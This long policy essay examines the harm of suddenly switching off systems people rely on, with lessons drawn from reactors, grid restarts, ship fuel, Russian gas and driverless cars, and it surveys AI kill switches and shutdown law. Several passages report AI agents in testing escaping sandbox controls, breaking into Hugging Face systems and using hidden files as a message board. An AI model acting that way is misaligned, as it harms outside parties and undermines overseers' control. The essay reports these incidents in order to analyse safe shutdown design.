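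### Reactors that stay hot

A nuclear reactor produces heat after it stops, because the products of splitting uranium continue to decay. A common approximation for this heat, as a share of full power, is

$$\frac{P}{P_0}\approx0.066\left(t^{-0.2}-(t+T)^{-0.2}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of seconds since the shutdown and $T$ is the number of seconds the reactor ran beforehand. For a reactor that has run for a year, this gives about 6% after one second, 1% after an hour, 0.5% after a day and 0.14% after a month. Half a percent sounds small, but for each of the two larger reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan it meant about 11 megawatts, enough to boil away the cooling water and melt the fuel. Switching off a reactor therefore does not put it in a safe state. Somebody has to cool it for a long time afterwards.

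When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, Fukushima Daiichi's three running reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the power lines to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and electrical switchboards, many of which were low in the buildings. The plant had several generators in case one failed, but a single flood could disable nearly all of them. All three reactors melted down over the next few days.

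The generators started, as they had in regular tests, but no test had shown whether they could run under water. A government-appointed inquiry found that the operators on duty at the oldest reactor had never run its isolation condenser, an emergency system that could remove heat without pumps. They lost track of whether it was working. Bainbridge had warned about this problem decades earlier.

Workers with a little more time and equipment did much better at Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, where one outside power line survived. They laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand to power the cooling pumps, and all four reactors reached a safe condition within days.

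Unlike a reactor, the imagined hospital's scheduler produces no heat after someone switches it off, and nothing inside it gets worse. An AI system that controlled a chemical plant would be more like a reactor, because the chemical process would still need control after the AI stopped.

### Restarting a dead power grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and controls. To restart a whole grid that has lost power, a process called a black start, operators need a few stations that can start unaided, usually hydroelectric ones. Each of these stations supplies a small area, and the operators add customers and other power stations in small steps, because a sudden mismatch between supply and demand would shut the area down again. They then join the areas together.

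Spain and Portugal had to do this on 28 April 2025. At 12:33 Spanish time, a cascade of excessive voltages disconnected power stations across the peninsula, and almost all of it lost power. Operators brought in electricity from France within about a quarter of an hour and from Morocco about twenty minutes later, while hydroelectric stations started up inside Spain. Portugal restored its transmission network shortly after midnight, and Spain restored its own at around four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the collapse.

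European rules require black-start stations to prove at least every three years that they can start unaided. These tests cover only one part of restarting a grid. Nobody can rehearse the whole procedure without blacking out a country, so the operators had to carry it out for the first time under pressure. They managed it in less than a day, which suggests that partial drills can be useful even when a complete one is impossible.

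The four Spanish reactors running when the blackout began shut down automatically and relied on diesel generators for cooling until outside power returned. Fukushima had the same fallback, which worked in Spain because no flood disabled the generators.

Sixteen hours was still long enough to do harm. Trains stopped between stations, many mobile phone masts went dead once their batteries ran out, and several people died in accidents linked to candles and portable generators. Phone networks also mattered for the restart, because people repairing a grid have to talk to each other. A fallback is useless if it needs the service it replaces, so an electricity company that relied on AI would need a way to restart the grid without any AI powered by that grid.

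### Removing a little cooling from ship fuel

The cases so far are parallels to termination shock, but ships created a small version of the climate problem itself. For decades they burned high-sulphur heavy oil. The pollution formed particles that reflected sunlight and brightened clouds over the ocean, which unintentionally masked a little of the warming from greenhouse gases.

On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, cut the permitted sulphur content of fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, and sulphur pollution from ships fell by roughly 80%. The rule was meant to protect people's lungs. A study submitted to the organisation had estimated that delaying it until 2025 would cause about 570,000 additional early deaths. Shipowners had years of notice and could switch to cleaner fuel or clean their exhaust gases, but nothing was in place to replace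 the cooling effect of the sulphur pollution.

Scientists disagree about how much this warmed the planet. Yuan and colleagues (2024) called the change an "inadvertent geoengineering termination shock" in the title of their paper. They calculated that it added 0.2 watts of heating per square metre of ocean and could double the rate of warming during the 2020s. They estimated about 0.16°C of extra warming within seven years. *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1* (Jordan and Henry, 2024) reports less than 0.05°C of extra warming over the decade, based on a full climate model.

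The two studies found nearly the same extra heating. Yuan and colleagues' figure is 0.2 watts per square metre of ocean. Because the ocean covers about 71% of the planet, that comes to about 0.14 watts averaged over the whole surface, roughly what Jordan and Henry found. The studies disagree mainly about how much and how quickly temperatures respond. Yuan and colleagues used a much simpler calculation for that step, so Jordan and Henry's lower estimate seems more likely. Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, put the heating itself several times higher, at about 0.5 watts.

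The argument is hard to settle from temperature measurements because the expected effect is so small that natural variation could easily hide it. Watson-Parris and colleagues (2025) ran 18 simulations with and without the new rule and found average warming of 0.03°C between 2020 and 2040, with a range from 0.09°C of cooling to 0.19°C of warming.

On most of these estimates, the ship-fuel rule supports Parker and Irvine's claim that the world could suddenly stop a few tenths of a degree of cooling without a disaster, but it provides little evidence about larger programmes. It also shows that a masking effect can build up without anyone measuring it, and that removing it can be the right decision. Similarly, a hospital might discover only after switching off an AI tool that the tool had been correcting people's mistakes.

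### Europe's exit from Russian gas

People sometimes escape a deep dependence. In 2021, over 40% of the European Union's imported gas came from Russia by pipeline. Pipelines are expensive to build and cheap to run, so each one made the next contract with Russia more attractive. Households bought gas boilers, and chemical companies built factories around cheap gas. Gazprom, the Russian state supplier, also controlled part of the fallback supply through Germany's largest gas storage site, which was nearly empty by the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

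In 2014 the European Commission had already modelled a six-month halt in Russian gas supplies. It found that households could stay warm if countries shared their gas, though some eastern members would face serious shortages. Several countries then built links that let gas flow in new directions.

Russia reduced gas deliveries to Europe during the spring and summer of 2022 and halted the main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Explosions wrecked that pipeline a month later. Europe bought liquefied gas, shipped mostly from the United States, and took more gas from Norway. Germany opened its first floating import terminal in December, less than a year after deciding to build it. EU gas demand also fell by about 18%. By 2023, Russian pipelines supplied only about 8% of the EU's imported gas.

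The worst of the dependence ended in under two years, faster than many people had thought possible. Ending the rest is taking much longer. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end the remaining pipeline imports by autumn 2027, more than five years after the invasion.

The exit was also expensive. Gas prices, normally about €20 per megawatt-hour, rose above €300 in August 2022, and EU governments set aside more than €500 billion to help households and companies with energy bills. Leaving accounts for only part of this, because prices had started to rise in 2021 and some of the money offset the cost of electricity. Outside Europe, Pakistan and Bangladesh could not outbid European buyers for gas shipments, and both suffered power cuts.

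Europe was also lucky that the winter was mild and that China bought less gas than usual because of its pandemic restrictions. The EU had storage for about a quarter of a year's consumption and had nearly filled it by November. This buffer gave Europe months to buy ships, terminals and insulation. A hospital with a buffer of only a few days could not protect itself this way, however much it was willing to pay.

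Europe's exit from Russian gas fits Unruh's theory that breaking lock-in may take an outside force. Governments had worried about Russian gas for years but still built more pipelines, and they changed course only because of a war. Europe also replaced one dependence with another, since the United States now supplies more than half of its liquefied gas.

### What the cases share and where they conflict

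The fallbacks that worked best were mostly already in regular use. Hydroelectric stations generate electricity every day, Norway was already selling gas, and phones were already receiving GPS signals when Galileo failed. The authorities closed Loran, which had few users, and passed over Credit Suisse's plan, which had none. This suggests that the imagined hospital would be better served by planners who schedule some of the operations every week than by planners who wait for an emergency. The diesel generators are a partial exception, because they worked in Spain despite standing idle most of the time.

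The cases support different conclusions about whether it is safe to wait. Europe postponed its exit for years and got through the crisis by spending heavily once it began. Fukushima's operators could not have solved their problem with money in the hours after the tsunami. The main difference is the length of the buffer period, so Europe's success is a poor reason to be complacent about AI control systems with short buffer periods.

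These cases also give mixed evidence on whether connections make a system safer. France and Morocco helped Spain restart its grid, but Portugal had lost power because its grid was tied to Spain's. UBS could rescue Credit Suisse because Switzerland had two giant banks, and the rescue left it with one.

In most of these cases, everybody wanted the service back. No one thought Spain should stay without power because electricity had proved unsafe. The sulphur rule and the break with Russia are closer to a deliberate AI shutdown. In both, people chose to give up something useful because it was also doing harm. The sulphur rule had a small effect on the climate, and the break with Russia succeeded at great expense.

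Famous cases are also a biased sample. Fukushima became famous because its backup failed, while the many times a reactor lost outside power and its generators started made no headlines. Judging backups by Fukushima therefore makes them look less reliable than they are. Europe's gas exit may mislead in the opposite direction, because people remember it as a success and rarely ask how it would have gone in a cold winter. When nobody has dared to end a dependence, there is no event to study.

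A fairer test would count every interruption of a given kind, including the uneventful ones. American regulators do this for reactors, publishing how often plants lose outside power and how long it takes to restore. Wu's registry of AI outages is a start, but it records when suppliers failed, not how their customers coped. Hospitals and grid operators would have to report that themselves, including outages that didn't disrupt their work.

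## Designing AI systems that can be stopped safely

Hospitals and grid operators could learn from records of past outages how well they coped, and engineers could then design systems that cope better. The engineers have two separate jobs, which are to halt the AI's computation and to end people's reliance on the AI. If they do the second job well, a hospital will still have a list of operations the morning after the AI is switched off.

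### Halting a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. The company has built a central off switch for the research stage. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch connects to every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

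OpenAI's switch for stopping AI models in development acts on the computers that run them, so it works even if a researcher never wrote a stop command into a program, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because those computers keep a temporary record of their permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

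The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide to stop the job, and a faster switch would not shorten that time. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

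Halting a model quickly stops its bad output but doesn't replace the work that people depend on it to do. The hospital has a few days before its staff lose track of the beds, so a halt that took 35 minutes would serve it almost as well as one that took 35 seconds. The hospital would benefit much more if its planners could produce a usable list a day sooner.

OpenAI's Control Room also stops all model output if it breaks down itself. This is sensible in a research lab, where an unnecessary stop loses only some work. In a hospital, the same design would shut down the AI every time the off switch had a fault. The opposite design would keep the AI running when the switch failed, but staff might then be unable to stop a dangerous system. OpenAI's design would suit a hospital only if the hospital's fallback were good enough that an unnecessary stop did little harm.

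### Where a stopped system can rest

Stopping a system is safe only if it leaves the system in a safe state, where it can stay without causing further harm. A lift is in a safe state when its car is stopped. Springs push the brakes on and electricity holds them off, so the car stops by itself when the power fails. An aircraft has no safe state until it lands, so designers give it several flight computers to keep its controls working after a fault.

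The hospital is more like the aircraft. It cannot operate without a schedule, but it could fall back to a reduced service by cancelling planned operations and having the planners run one emergency list by hand. That would be safe for a few days but would become harmful as the patients whose operations were cancelled got worse.

Engineers have developed the idea of safe stopping most fully for driverless cars. A car that cannot or should not finish its trip enters a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping. The United Nations' new global rules for automated driving use a similar term, "mitigated risk condition". The rules also require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and keep monitoring their cars on the road (UN News, 2026). Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake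 on. The guidance does not prescribe how the car reaches that state, because that depends on the situation and the car.

A stopped car can still be in a dangerous place. SAE, the vehicle engineers' standards body, proposed wording in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that would require cars to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that the UN text does not define an unsafe place to stop, or require manufacturers to report that a car stopped in one. A car could therefore reach its mitigated risk condition in the middle of a crossroads without anyone having to report it.

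Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them (Fortune, 2025). The taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

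An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose cars send 10 requests a minute on an ordinary day, and 10 assistants can each answer two a minute, which gives them twice the capacity they need. If a blackout raises the number of requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 10 minutes for an answer.

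In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who helped develop the ideas behind automated-driving rules, argues for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car merely pauses in a live lane until a person helps it, Smith would class it as a car that still needs a human to take over, whatever the company calls it. A stopping place that is safe for one car also may not be safe for several hundred at once. Some of the taxis were blocking each other, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order.

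Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests for human help by reducing how many the cars send, but it doesn't increase the staff's capacity to answer them.

### Handing a power grid to a simpler controller

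A power grid shows what a full handover would involve, because supply has to match demand every second. Suppose an AI system decides every five minutes how much each power station should generate, and its operators halt it after finding a dangerous fault.

For the first few seconds after the AI is switched off, nobody needs to do anything. Each power station keeps running at the output the AI last set. If demand rises, the grid's frequency drops slightly below its normal 50 cycles a second, and a governor at each station detects the drop and raises the station's output. Governors rely on local measurements, so they work without the AI.

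Within a minute, ordinary software takes over and runs the stations in a fixed order, from cheapest to most expensive, with wider safety margins than the AI kept. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this kind of arrangement in 2001, in which a simple, well-understood controller backs up a complex one. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747.

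A simple controller can take over from the AI only if the AI has left the grid in a condition the controller can manage. Suppose a power line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts. The AI predicts the flow to within 2%, so it can load the line to about 980. The simple controller's predictions can be off by 10%, so it should stay near 900. Lines heat up gradually, so a controller usually has several minutes to reduce the flow. If the power stations could not respond that fast, the AI would always have to stay at 900 too, giving up 80 megawatts of cheap electricity in case somebody needed to switch it off. An AI that loaded the line to 980 anyway would look more efficient but be harder to stop.

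If supply still falls short, the grid sheds load. Storage stations that are pumping water uphill stop first, because customers don't notice. Factories that are paid to accept interruptions go next. In mainland Europe, automatic relays start disconnecting ordinary customers when the frequency falls to 49 cycles a second, and disconnect more in steps if it keeps falling. The relays cut off whole districts, so network operators try to leave out those with hospitals and other essential services.

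Other machines may respond to the same event in ways the grid's engineers did not plan. On 9 August 2019, relays cut off about 1.1 million customers in Britain after two large generators failed. Everyone had power again within an hour, but train passengers faced delays for much longer. Trains of one type had shut down when the frequency dropped, a protective response their designers intended, and some could not be restarted until a technician arrived.

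Operators then take over the decisions that the simple controller makes badly, such as which stations to start in time for the evening peak. A large station can take hours to start, so they need a plan quickly. Before the shutdown, the AI could have filed a plan for the next day every hour, in a form that the operators can read. Since they halted the AI for making dangerous decisions, ordinary software should have checked each plan against the grid's physical limits when the AI filed it.

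Restarting the AI is also hazardous. OpenAI describes an incident in which a protective circuit breaker paused the software that assigns computers to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took many of the computers out of service, which disrupted the models for about half an hour. A grid operator would therefore delete any instructions left over from before the halt and give the repaired AI, or its replacement, fresh data. At first, the AI would only make suggestions, which the operators would compare with the simple controller's choices without carrying them out. It would then take back control of the grid one region at a time.

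Most of this sequence comes from conventional power engineering, and there seems to be no public record of anyone using it to take back control of a grid from an AI. The British relays and OpenAI's circuit breaker suggest that the problems would be in the connections between systems, which testing each system separately would miss.

### What a usable fallback costs

Independence is the hardest quality to check. The disruption that followed the circuit breaker's release affected models from GPT-4o mini to o3 and the coding model Codex, so a customer that had planned to switch between them would have had trouble with all of them. Outsiders may also be unable to see what systems share. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty change in July 2025 to a group of computers that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some services for customers.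 The change disrupted ChatGPT's search function for about 35 minutes.

A hospital can avoid much of the risk that its AI system and its fallback fail together by choosing a fallback with a different model, supplier and data centre, or one with no AI at all. Older scheduling software would produce worse schedules, but it would be unlikely to share a fault with a language model. The hospital would have to pay to maintain this software and keep its data current. Switching between AI suppliers has been tested in ordinary outages, with mixed results in September 2026, when several suppliers failed together, but not when every supplier's model had the same dangerous fault.

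The fallback also needs to fit in the old system's place. If every scheduler reads and writes the same format, the hospital can remove one and connect another. The nearest real test is the Pentagon's exit from Claude, where replacing the models was quick but replacing the prompts and workflows built around them took months. A common format would have to cover those as well. It would also limit the hospital to features that all the products share, so the hospital might have to give up the best product's best feature.

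People can take over from an AI system only if they can see the current state of its work. Many hospitals already keep copies of patient records on separate computers for use when the main system fails. For an AI scheduler, the copy would also have to show which changes were half finished, what patients had been promised, and why one patient had been put ahead of another. Requiring plans that people can follow may rule out some of the most efficient ones. Hospitals have used such copies during ordinary computer failures, but keeping records of an AI's unfinished work is mostly untested.

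Spare capacity costs money even when nothing goes wrong. European grid operators keep about 3,000 megawatts ready on the mainland, enough to replace two very large power stations. If $n$ equal AI suppliers serve a group of hospitals, and the others must be able to absorb the loss of any one, each needs spare capacity equal to this share of its normal load:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}$$

If one of three equal suppliers is stopped, each of the other two must increase its output by half to replace it. With five suppliers the increase is a quarter, and with eleven it is a tenth. Unequal suppliers need more spare capacity, because the rest must be able to replace the largest. Stopping one supplier would therefore be much less disruptive in a market with many of similar size, provided they did not all depend on the same model or cloud company.

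The only way to find out whether these measures work is to stop the AI on purpose while people are using it. Netflix has tested ordinary software this way for more than a decade, with a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random during working hours. Such tests reveal hidden shared dependencies and shortages of capacity, though they may not keep people's skills fresh. Briefly interrupting a film harms nobody, but a hospital running such a test would need to keep the AI ready to resume and have extra staff on duty.

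How busy a system is when it is switched off matters as much as how it is switched off. Waymo says its practice of asking for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts, and it broke down only when a third of the city lost power. A hospital that switched off its scheduler at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would learn little about how it would manage without it on a busy Monday in January. It could start with tests in quiet hours and work up to busy ones, but it would have to accept delays to some planned operations.

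### Tasks that stop halfway

An AI agent can also be dangerous to halt because of what it has already started. In *Abortable plans*, a 2016 entry in the online reference work Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has to paint a car pink. It builds tiny machines that copy themselves and do the painting. A shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines may keep copying themselves.

Yudkowsky proposes a second button, for aborting the plan. The AI would design the machines so that, on a signal, they and all their copies quietly destroyed themselves. The plan as a whole would then have little effect on the world whenever somebody cancelled it. The AI has to arrange this before it starts, because it cannot clean up once it is off.

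Stopping an AI system partway through a task can leave things worse than either finishing the task or never starting it. Suppose a hospital's scheduler is rearranging Thursday's operations, and it removes 30 patients from their old slots before assigning new ones. If someone halts it between the two steps, those 30 patients have no operation scheduled. Similarly, an AI managing a power grid might shut down one power station just before starting another, and a halt at that moment would leave the operators without either station.

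Databases have long been able to prepare a whole set of changes separately and then switch to them in a single step, so a crash leaves either the old version or the new one. An AI scheduler could write its new list alongside the old one and switch in the same way. Physical actions can't be switched in a single step, but the AI can often do them in a safer order, for example by starting a second power station before shutting down the first. This uses some extra fuel, since both stations run for a while. Where no order is safe, as in surgery that has already begun, the system has to finish the task before it stops.

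Staff who are stopping the AI because they no longer trust it will not want it to carry out the abort, even if that takes only a few more actions. The hospital would therefore need clean-up steps that its planners or ordinary software could perform from the AI's records. The hospital could then use the abort button when the plan had become unnecessary, and the shutdown button when the AI itself was the problem.

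During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, they also left files in one of OpenAI's internal services and used it as a message board. Switching off the agents would not by itself have deleted the files or made the compromised systems safe again, and investigators had to establish what the agents had done. Arbital's account describes what a better-behaved AI would do but gives no method for training an AI to do this reliably.

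### Requirements for stopping SRM

Stardust, a company that develops SRM technology, has proposed requirements for a controllable system. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) covers particles, aircraft and instruments together. The company has an interest in persuading governments that SRM can be controllable, but most of the requirements are specific enough for others to check.

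The proposal requires both a rapid shutdown and a gradual one. After a sudden halt, the particles' effect on sunlight must fall by about 63% in roughly a year and become negligible after about five. To avoid termination shock, the operators must also be able to reduce the effect slowly, over years and up to a decade. An AI control system likewise needs an emergency halt and a gradual phase-out for all other cases.

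A decade would be far too short to shut down a large programme, which would need 50 years for each degree of cooling under Parker and Irvine's limit. Stopping it that quickly would itself cause a termination shock, yet the proposal does not limit the amount of cooling.

Rapidly shutting down stratospheric aerosol injection has an advantage over shutting down an AI system, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere without any action by operators, whereas a bad booking or a stolen password remains a problem until someone deals with it.

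Waxman and colleagues also say that operators should be able to predict the effect of SRM on sunlight to within 10%, measure it, and adjust it within about a month. They use sunlight to check whether the system is working because natural variation can hide SRM's effects on the climate. Similarly, a hospital could measure every month how many operations its fallback can schedule, rather than wait for an outage to reveal harm to patients.

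Before full use, the system would go through two pilot phases. The first would change the energy reaching the planet by far less than 0.1%, and the second by about 0.1%. These pilots would test whether the particles went where they should. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that experiments too small to affect the climate cannot establish what a global programme would do to it. Running an AI scheduler alongside the planners has the same weakness, because it tests the AI's suggestions before anyone depends on them.

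Another suggestion is to tag particles, so that scientists who find one can tell when and where it entered the stratosphere. A hospital could similarly label every booking with the system and version that made it. After stopping a faulty scheduler, the planners could find its bookings, check those first, and leave the rest of the list alone.

These requirements all concern the system that does the cooling, not a replacement for it. Waxman and colleagues leave the methods for verifying them to later work, and nobody has built a system that meets them. A hospital that applied the whole list to its scheduler could start it gradually, monitor it closely and switch it off at will, but would still have to find planners to take over the work.

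## Who can order a shutdown and what rules keep one possible

Even a well-designed off switch needs somebody with the authority and the will to use it. Suppose the imagined hospital's scheduler has a fault that makes it rank some emergency patients too low. Leaving it on harms those patients, while switching it off would mostly harm other people, such as patients waiting for new hips. The power to switch it off may belong to the hospital's board, the company that supplies the underlying model, or a government on another continent.

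This separation can lead to two opposite mistakes. The board is likely to shut the model down too late, because it would have to answer for every operation it cancelled on Monday, while a missed emergency might never be traced to the scheduler. A security agency worried about cyberattacks could stop the model too readily, since it would be blamed for an attack but might never hear about the cancelled operations. The pessimists focus on the first mistake, but the second directly causes termination shock.

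A fair-minded official would also lack information. The supplier may know how dangerous the fault is, but only the hospitals can measure their own fallback gaps. If 200 hospitals used the model and each had a gap of 30 operations a week, there would be 6,000 fewer operations a week if it were stopped. Nobody would know that total unless hospitals had to measure and report their gaps beforehand.

### Institutions for ending a climate programme

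In *Governing the Termination Problem in Solar Radiation Management*, Rabitz (2018) examines the ways an SRM programme could collapse and which institutions might prevent each one. The article proposes excludable benefits, scientific oversight and phase-out mechanisms. It concludes that the termination problem raises fewer difficulties for international governance than people usually assume.

Cooling is non-excludable, meaning that the countries paying for the aerosols can't withhold it from a country that stops paying. Each country therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and the programme might collapse for lack of money. Members could reduce that risk by giving only contributors another benefit, such as a vote on how much to cool.

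The supplier of an AI service can cut off anyone who doesn't pay, but it is harder to exclude non-payers from a shared fallback. Suppose 20 hospitals each pay for two reserve planners, and any member in trouble can call on all 40. A hospital that paid nothing would still hope for help, and refusing would harm its patients, so the threat of exclusion is not very credible. A health ministry would probably have to make membership compulsory. The pool would also do little against a fault that hit all 20 hospitals, since they would all need the planners at once.

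Scientific oversight transfers better from SRM to AI. With SRM, an independent panel could tell a government whether the spraying or the weather had caused a drought. A similar panel for AI could judge whether a reported fault was real and how many models shared it. But it would also have to inspect the hospitals that use the model, because studying the model alone would not show how much harm a shutdown would do.

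A phase-out mechanism specifies in advance what triggers a withdrawal and how fast it proceeds. Countries might agree to begin one once a certain share of them asked for it. But if most countries wanted to end SRM and the United States and China did not, those two could carry on. A health ministry could order its own hospitals to begin a year-long phase-out if a scheduler's error rate stayed too high for two months, but it has much less power over a foreign supplier, or over a foreign government that wants the model switched off immediately. Rabitz's optimism therefore seems more justified for planned exits from AI than for urgent ones.

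### Export controls as an off switch

In June 2026, the US government got an AI model switched off worldwide in one evening. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on its export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to restrict access to an AI model.

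The legal basis is open to dispute. Customers of a hosted model send questions and receive answers, but the model never leaves the supplier's servers. Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to such use. A Harvard Law Review essay also finds the export regulations a strained fit.

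The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 comes closest to requiring the government to weigh the harm of a shutdown. It declares a policy of using export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy of the United States". This is weak protection for people who depend on a model, because the policy doesn't cover harm outside the American economy, such as to a hospital in Lyon, and the act exempts these decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face. When Rozenshtein wrote, three days after the order, the government had published neither its legal basis nor an estimate of the damage.

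According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic objected to the recall of such a widely used model over a narrow flaw. The objection was reasonable, but Anthropic was losing sales. An official with no stake in the model should have been making that argument or testing it.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. Two weeks later, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", including their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. So officials listed the users who most needed the model only after cutting off access. For a model that ran hospitals, they would need such a list before ordering a shutdown.

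Critics with different politics object to the process. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, says the directive amounted to mandatory approval of models, which the president's own executive order had just ruled out. The progressive Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Those standards could include the missing step, an estimate of what the model's users would lose.

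### The European Commission's power of recall

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and require the supplier to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "where necessary and appropriate". If the supplier refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

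The Commission can discuss the problem with the supplier before imposing a measure, and normally has to give it at least ten working days to respond, though it can move faster in an emergency. Ten days' notice would help a hospital that had a fallback ready, but the right to a hearing belongs to the supplier, and the Commission doesn't have to tell the supplier's customers.

The act does not explicitly require the Commission to weigh the harm a recall would cause. But under the EU's general principle of proportionality, a measure must not go further than its purpose requires. A supplier could therefore argue in court that restricting one dangerous use would have been enough, or that a recall would do more damage than the fault. This is more protection against a harmful recall than the American order offered, but the weighing might happen only after the model had been withdrawn.

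### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive wants the US government to be able to intervene earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would combine risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and limits on the pace of development. It rejects a general pause. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that, under Amodei's proposals, a defined administrative process would let the government block the release, training or internal use of an advanced model that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Days before the June order, Amodei had asked for a power to block deployment, along with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

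This test considers only the danger from the model and leaves out the harm of stopping it. The omission matters little for a model still in training, because no hospital depends on it yet and customers can keep using the previous one. That is the best argument for acting early. Delay still has a downside, since Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. The omission would matter a great deal if officials applied the test to a model that had been dispatching ambulances for five years.

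In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) says the proposal comes close to requiring a licence to train a model, because an agency could stop a model that had become too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on the same day, but Parekh notes that they didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

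David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the many small custom models inside businesses cannot. Arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but twice the revenue of one earning $10 million.

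VandeHei and Allen answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and modify them. That is a reason to regulate small models, but it doesn't reduce the cost. A better answer is to exempt models below a certain capability, and Amodei's proposal is about frontier models, the most advanced ones.

Regulatory capture would also make shutdowns harder, because losing one supplier is harder to cover for when there are few others. A safety law that drove out smaller companies could leave governments with fewer ways to replace a model, even if it gave them stronger powers to stop one.

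Suspicion of Amodei's motives doesn't settle whether the proposal is right. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Karpf also thinks an unrestrained race between a few companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Both critics agree that Amodei has a stake in the rules, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether to have any.

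### Duties to make stopping possible

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that directly mentioned the harm a shutdown could cause, but it did not become law. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a very large model promptly, and to describe the conditions for doing so, before training it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), this requirement applied only to models the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people downloaded and ran.

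A developer ordering a full shutdown would have had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk that the shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". No other rule for AI developers discussed here mentions this danger so explicitly. But the clause left the developer to weigh the risk, and a developer would seldom know whether a particular hospital still had planners. It also didn't require hospitals to keep them. A reluctant developer could have cited the clause as a reason to leave a dangerous model running.

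Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. His objection is reasonable when applied to termination shock, since shutting down a small, old model that dispatches ambulances can leave a larger fallback gap than shutting down a huge chatbot. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to be able to shut a model down.

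The EU's AI Act does base its rules on how people use a system. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including ones that help run electricity supplies, dispatch ambulances or triage emergency patients. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it for these uses until as late as December 2027, so it has either not taken effect yet or done so only recently.

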